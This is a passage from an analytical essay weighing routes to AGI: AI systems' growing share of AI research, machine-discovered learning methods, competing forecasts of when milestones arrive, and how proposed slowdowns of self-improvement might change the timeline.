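On the automated-researcher route, LLMs would have to find the missing learning algorithm. If that algorithm is a combination of existing ideas, as AlphaGo was, the Riemann proof is strong evidence that LLMs could find it. A similar search might have brought Gallager's method to Pearl's field twenty years sooner. If the algorithm depends on a concept that nobody has yet, the mathematical results are much weaker evidence. Byrnes predicts that LLMs will fail when they have to build a long series of new concepts on top of one another. The mathematical results don't settle that dispute, because the theta lifts in Claude's long chain were already in its training data.

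### An enzyme system and a dispute over credit

Discoveries in biology are harder to attribute. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its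 own?* (2026) that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

Both accounts could be true. Two groups that search the same public databases for relatives of CRISPR may well find the same thing, particularly if the people who write the instructions know where biologists expect to find something. A full record of those instructions would help show how much of the discovery was Claude's. Mathematicians have had a similar argument. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett reports rumors, which OpenAI denied, about the origins of the company's September proof. But a dispute over credit doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, whereas the enzyme system's importance depends on experiments that nobody had reported when the dispute began.

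### How much AI research AI is doing

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae reports in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) that engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

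These figures measure code output, which is a poor guide to progress. Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code output since 2024 does not mean that its models are improving 45 times as fast. The group that ABC News cited in November estimated that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. The different starting dates cannot explain so large a gap. When code takes less effort to write, engineers build tools and run tests they would previously have skipped, and most of these matter less than the code they would have written anyway.

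In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate work like their own, so the 26% could easily be too high. The increase is more convincing than the level, because a rater with a constant bias would have overestimated February's share as well. Even so, an AI can lead a project that contains no new idea, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model.

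Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI development. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

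Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a quite different impression in an interview published a few weeks later, on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The situation may have changed since the October report, or he may have been counting help from AI that the steady trend already included. AI could be essential to progress without speeding it up if its contribution grows while each improvement gets harder to find. The October report deserves more weight on speed because it compared the company's progress with a trend.

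The two companies' figures are compatible because Anthropic measured how much of the work Claude does, while Google DeepMind measured how fast the results arrive. If something other than labor is in short supply, a model's share of the work can rise a long way before the results speed up.

### Learning methods that machines have found

The most relevant evidence against Patel's doubts would be an AI system finding a new way for machines to learn that kept working at large scale. A few cases come close, but none quite meets that description.

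Google researchers led by Xiangning Chen found an optimizer called Lion in 2023. An optimizer is the rule that turns the penalty for a wrong answer into a change in each weight. Their software started with a standard optimizer and made random changes to its code, keeping the versions that trained small networks best. The researchers then simplified the winner by hand. Lion moves every weight by the same amount at each step and decides only the direction, so it needs less memory than the usual method. It also worked at scale, and Google used it in a system for search advertising. But Lion changes only one component of training, it did not become the standard way to train LLMs, and the program that found it was not an LLM.

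In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a computer to search for a reinforcement-learning rule. Many agents used the same rule, a neural network, to learn in many different environments, while an outer training process adjusted the rule so that agents using it earned more reward. On a standard set of Atari games, the finished rule outperformed rules designed by people, and it also did well in environments that weren't used in the search. The system that discovered it had no childlike abilities, so this is better evidence than evolution that a poor learner can find a good learning method in a reasonable time. However, the agents were far smaller than leading LLMs, and a rule for learning games from reward is very different from one for learning an office's habits.

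AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system from 2025, does use LLMs. They propose changes to a program, and the system keeps the ones that score best on an automatic test. AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut the model's total training time by 1%. An LLM therefore sped up the training of later LLMs at full scale, but it didn't change the training method.

It is hard to find a public example of an LLM conceiving a new learning method that a leading company then used to train its main models. This is only moderate evidence against the automated-researcher route, because LLMs have been good enough to lead research projects for less than a year, and a company that found such a method would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

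### Why research directions are hard to check

Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI. Williams instead considers the possibility that the intelligence needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that an AI could solve the hardest math problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

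Much depends on how much of AI research people can test conclusively. Some of it is almost as easy to check as a proof. If an AI rewrites training software, an engineer can confirm within minutes that the new version gives the same answers and runs faster. AlphaEvolve's improvements were of this kind.

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a research direction has no fixed statement to prove, so even a failure is hard to interpret. If a researcher suggests storing new concepts in a separate network and the first version fails, the idea may be wrong, the code may have an error, or the network may be too small. A failed proof is less ambiguous because the proof checker rejects a particular step.

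Success is also ambiguous, because results from small networks often don't carry over to large ones. A computer checked the Riemann proof within a day, but testing whether a system could do the clerk's job would require a month's worth of letters.

Even in mathematics, Lean can't determine whether a result was worth proving or which idea in it will be useful. Mathematicians still make those judgments, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported in early November that they were racing to simplify AI proofs. Tao has proposed that his field give less credit for finding proofs and more for digesting them, until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI researchers have always relied on this kind of judgment to decide what to try next, and they have no checker to fall back on when their judgment is poor.

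### Costly experiments and good judgment

Suppose a company can run 20 large-scale experiments a year, and 1% of its researchers' ideas would work at that scale. If it picks ideas at random, it can expect one success every five years. Generating a hundred times as many ideas would not raise that rate, because the company could still test only 20 a year.

Small experiments help by filtering out bad ideas before the large experiments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones pass a small experiment. Out of 10,000 ideas, 80 good ones and 990 bad ones would pass, so about 7.5% of the passing ideas would be good. Twenty large experiments would then produce about 1.5 successes a year. But the company would need fewer than 200 ideas to find 20 that pass. The other 9,800 would be useful only if someone could tell which passing ideas are the most promising.

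Better judgment would raise the total further. If researchers could cut the proportion of bad ideas that pass from 10% to 5%, the company could expect 2.8 successes a year from the same 20 experiments. An automated researcher that learns poorly could be at a real disadvantage in making these judgments. A million copies can produce enormous amounts of code and numbers of ideas, but computing power limits how many of those ideas they can test. The steady trend at Google DeepMind is what one would expect if AI had made ideas and code easy to produce while large experiments remained hard to run.

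Judgment is also hard to train by reward. By Turing's argument about rewards and punishments, twenty experiments a year that each end in success or failure provide at most 20 bits of information, whereas a model that practices proofs can get millions of verdicts from a checker. An LLM would have to acquire most of its judgment in other ways. It can read decades of published research, and a company can give it records of unpublished failures, which few human researchers have seen in such numbers. The figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't show whether that is a good substitute for years of running experiments, which is the same question that Patel raised about the saxophone.

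How much these limits matter depends on the missing algorithm. If its benefits appear only in very large models, limited computing power will hold back automated researchers about as much as human ones. If Byrnes is right that about ten chips are enough to train a human-like learner in weeks, a company with 100,000 chips could run 10,000 full trials at once. Automated researchers would then have a great advantage over the small groups Byrnes expects to make the discovery, if someone gave them a good test of whether a system had learned.

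## How long each route might take

In November 2026, six forecasters predicted that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. Patel expects AGI to take another decade or two. Patel and the forecasters disagree about what LLMs can discover, but they are also predicting different things, since an AI could be a superb AI researcher without being AGI.

### Dates for language models themselves

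The earliest dates for the extension route come from Anthropic. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt the company's forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work through a computer as a remote employee does. His examples of its abilities include proving unsolved theorems, writing difficult codebases from scratch and writing extremely good novels. Claude has already done the first of these. Anthropic might therefore fairly claim to have met much of its definition in 2027, even if no model could yet do a clerk's job. When Amodei spoke to Patel in February 2026, he gave even odds that powerful AI would arrive in one to three years.

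AI researchers as a group were much more skeptical in 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That is evidence against the extension route, or at least against its simplest version, in which developers add computing power and data and change little else. An LLM with a new kind of memory might not count as a current approach. Some respondents may also have changed their minds since LLMs learned to play ARC-AGI-3's games and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

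The survey provides little information about automated research. Suppose a respondent gives LLMs a 10% chance of becoming AGI themselves. If they don't, she thinks LLMs and people are equally likely to find the design that does. She belongs with the 76%, yet she puts the chance that AGI comes through LLMs at 55% (10% plus half of the remaining 90%).

### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones on the way to AGI. The earliest is the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

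An automated coder doesn't have to be AGI. A company could prefer AI engineers to human ones while people still decided which experiments were worth running. The AI could even be worse than people at some programming tasks if it were fast enough at the rest to compensate. Software engineering is also only one occupation, and one where a computer can check much of the work.

The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The automated-researcher route needs such an AI, but it may not be AGI either. The group reserves that term for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between this milestone and AGI is how long automated researchers would take to find whatever is still missing, and Patel doubts they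 would find it at all.

The forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the group's members, have shifted by a lot, both earlier and later. The table gives their medians, the dates by which they thought each milestone was as likely as not to have been reached. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records the figures for 2025.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
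|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | – |
| August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | – |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change shows how much these dates depend on a few inputs. The group's model then relied on time horizons, the length of programming tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one.

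A simplified version of the calculation starts from a horizon of one hour and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year. Reaching three years of work takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one year of work takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. The shorter target and the faster rate are both fairly modest changes, but together they bring the date forward by about two years. The group's own model gives earlier dates because it lets the doublings speed up.

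### Why the dates moved again in November

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, spent part of the fall examining Anthropic's research from the inside. It estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

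All six now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development by a lot. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They tried several methods. One assumes that AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try next, will keep improving at its recent rate, and gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the older model's simulated futures that match METR's estimate.

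The agreement between these results means less than it seems to, because they rely heavily on recent evidence from one company, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The February date deserves the least weight because it depends on futures to which the model gave a very low probability, and a model that was wrong about 2026 may well be wrong about later years. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

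The other large uncertainty is whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if it does, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Suppose AI progress takes six months to double its own speed. If each further doubling requires the same amount of work, the next takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and the infinite series adds up to one year. But if each doubling requires twice as much work as the last, every one takes six months. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress further. Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up in October suggests that at least one leading company was not yet on the faster path.

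The trends mostly measure how quickly LLMs help to build better LLMs, which may not lead to AGI even if the trends continue. Research taste is more relevant, because it affects what an automated researcher would look for. But skill at choosing among experiments on LLMs may not carry over to inventing a different kind of learner.

### Patel's dates

In his June 2025 essay, Patel put even odds on AI being able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on it learning on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work, by 2032. By December he was writing of AGI arriving in the next decade or two, roughly 2035 to 2045.

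Patel's standard, the automation of 95% of knowledge work, is close to the AI Futures team's standard of all white-collar work, so little of their disagreement about this milestone comes from definitions. The AI Futures team thinks AI could get there by the end of 2027, largely because AI systems would do the remaining research. Patel expects people to make the first progress on continual learning and to need years of further work.

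Patel's December estimate predates nearly all the AI discoveries of 2026, which would probably change it at least a little. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved by more than a year in the same period. But faster discovery doesn't answer Patel's objection if the discoveries don't require learning on the job. In August 2026 he was still arguing that no set of notes could replace that kind of learning.

### Waiting for a new paradigm

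The from-scratch route has no trend to extend, because nobody can measure how close people are to an idea they haven't had. In May 2026 Scott Alexander instead estimated the wait from the timing of earlier advances, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted some time will probably last about as long again.

Suppose the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, and that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between that advance and the next. The wait will last more than another *t* years only if less than *a*/(*a* + *t*) of the gap has passed so far. So the chance of still waiting after *t* more years is

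a / (a + t)

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander first applies the rule to an advance as big as the transformer, which is nine years old. The rule gives a 9/18 chance that no comparable advance arrives in the next nine years, so the median wait is nine years. It gives a 9/12 chance that none arrives in the next three, which leaves a 25% chance that one does. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within about five. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility that it will arrive around 2030.

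The same formula equally supports expecting a long wait. It gives a 9/36 (25%) chance that the next advance comparable to the transformer will take more than 27 years, which is the same as the chance that it will take less than three. The chance that it will take more than 81 years is 10%.

The result also depends on the choice of starting point. Alexander lists landmarks from the first neural networks in the 1950s to models that reason in writing, and counting from a different landmark produces a very different result.

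| Last comparable advance | Median wait | 25% chance within | 25% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 177 years |

Alexander chose the middle two landmarks because of what critics of LLMs believe. LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning without being an LLM, so the transformer is the natural comparison for his view. Marcus expects deep learning to be combined with something else, so deep learning itself is a better comparison for his. Byrnes is harder to place because, if AGI requires an algorithm unlike any the field has found, none of the landmarks is comparable. The count should then perhaps start with the beginning of the field, about 70 years ago.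 The formula allows a median of 70 years, though few people would defend it.

The assumption about where today falls in the gap between paradigms is also doubtful, because people are asking about the next paradigm during a boom that the last one created. If people tend to ask soon after a big advance, more of the gap remains than the rule implies, and its estimates are too short.

Alexander thinks these estimates are more likely to be too long, because AI has far more researchers than it used to and will soon have AI researchers as well. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every three years and each year of one person's work is equally likely to produce the advance. The field would then do as much work in about 2.7 years as it has done since 2017, making 2.7 years the new median wait. The wait would have a 25% chance of exceeding 5.6 years, rather than 27. But most of the new researchers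 work on LLMs, and researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. Alexander says that the growing number of researchers and the increasing difficulty of discoveries usually offset each other, keeping the time between advances about constant.

The commenter on Byrnes's essay who estimated the computing in a human lifetime gave a new kind of AI at most a 25% chance of arriving within ten years. Alexander's rule gives 53% when counting from the transformer and 38% when counting from the start of deep learning. It would give 25% if the count started in 1996.

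After someone invents a new paradigm, companies would also need time to develop it. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, but Alexander argues that most of this time went into scaling up, which companies have now done. He suggests that if someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to invest in it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. The hardware could plausibly be ready that quickly, particularly if training takes only as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. Companies would still have to recognize that the idea was promising, write fast software for it and work out what to teach it. Text was already available to train transformers, but a system that learned from its own experience might need an environment to practice in. A year or two for this work seems more realistic than a few months,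 though that is still much shorter than the wait for the idea.

Alexander advises forecasting AI by extending the progress of LLMs, even if they never become AGI, because a new paradigm would probably take over where they stopped. This works if the new paradigm is ready when LLMs stall. If they stalled in 2028 and the new paradigm came in 2040, the forecast would be twelve years too early.

### How deliberate delays could change the order

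The AI Futures dates assume that nobody slows AI development much, but some companies have begun to talk about slowing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slower progress, partly because AI had started to speed up its own development. He wrote that an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to make them safer.

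On November 30, Amodei (2026) followed this with specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejects a full stop but calls for laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees are moving from work on more powerful models to projects that include alignment.

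The postponement has a small effect, mainly on the extension route. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if one company waits and its rivals don't, the date of the first AGI may hardly change.

A separate proposal directly targets automated research. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if only six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the point of no return, the waits would add 84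 days in total.

Häggström's calculation overstates the delay by assuming that progress stops during each wait, since researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one triples it. During a 90-day wait, researchers would then lose 90 days' worth of unaided work, which they could make up in 30 days with the new model. Over six generations, the legal waiting period would delay progress by about six months on this assumption and about 18 months on Häggström's.

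Delays like these would change which route reaches AGI first only if they were longer than the gap between the routes. Suppose LLMs would otherwise lead to AGI in two years. By Alexander's rule, with the transformer as the reference, people have an 18% chance of finding a new paradigm first. An 18-month delay to LLMs would raise that to 28%, and a five-year pause would raise it to 44%. The proposed waits would therefore probably not change the order, but a long pause could make the two routes almost equally likely to come first. These figures leave out the time needed to scale up a new paradigm and assume that the search for one continues at its usual pace.

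That last assumption depends on how the law defines the models it covers. Amodei's waiting period would apply when a model with significantly greater capabilities helps to improve future frontier models. The kind of human-like learner Byrnes expects might seem too small and unimpressive to count as a frontier model. A company might then be allowed to use its newest LLM to work on that design immediately, but have to wait three months before using it to help develop the next LLM.
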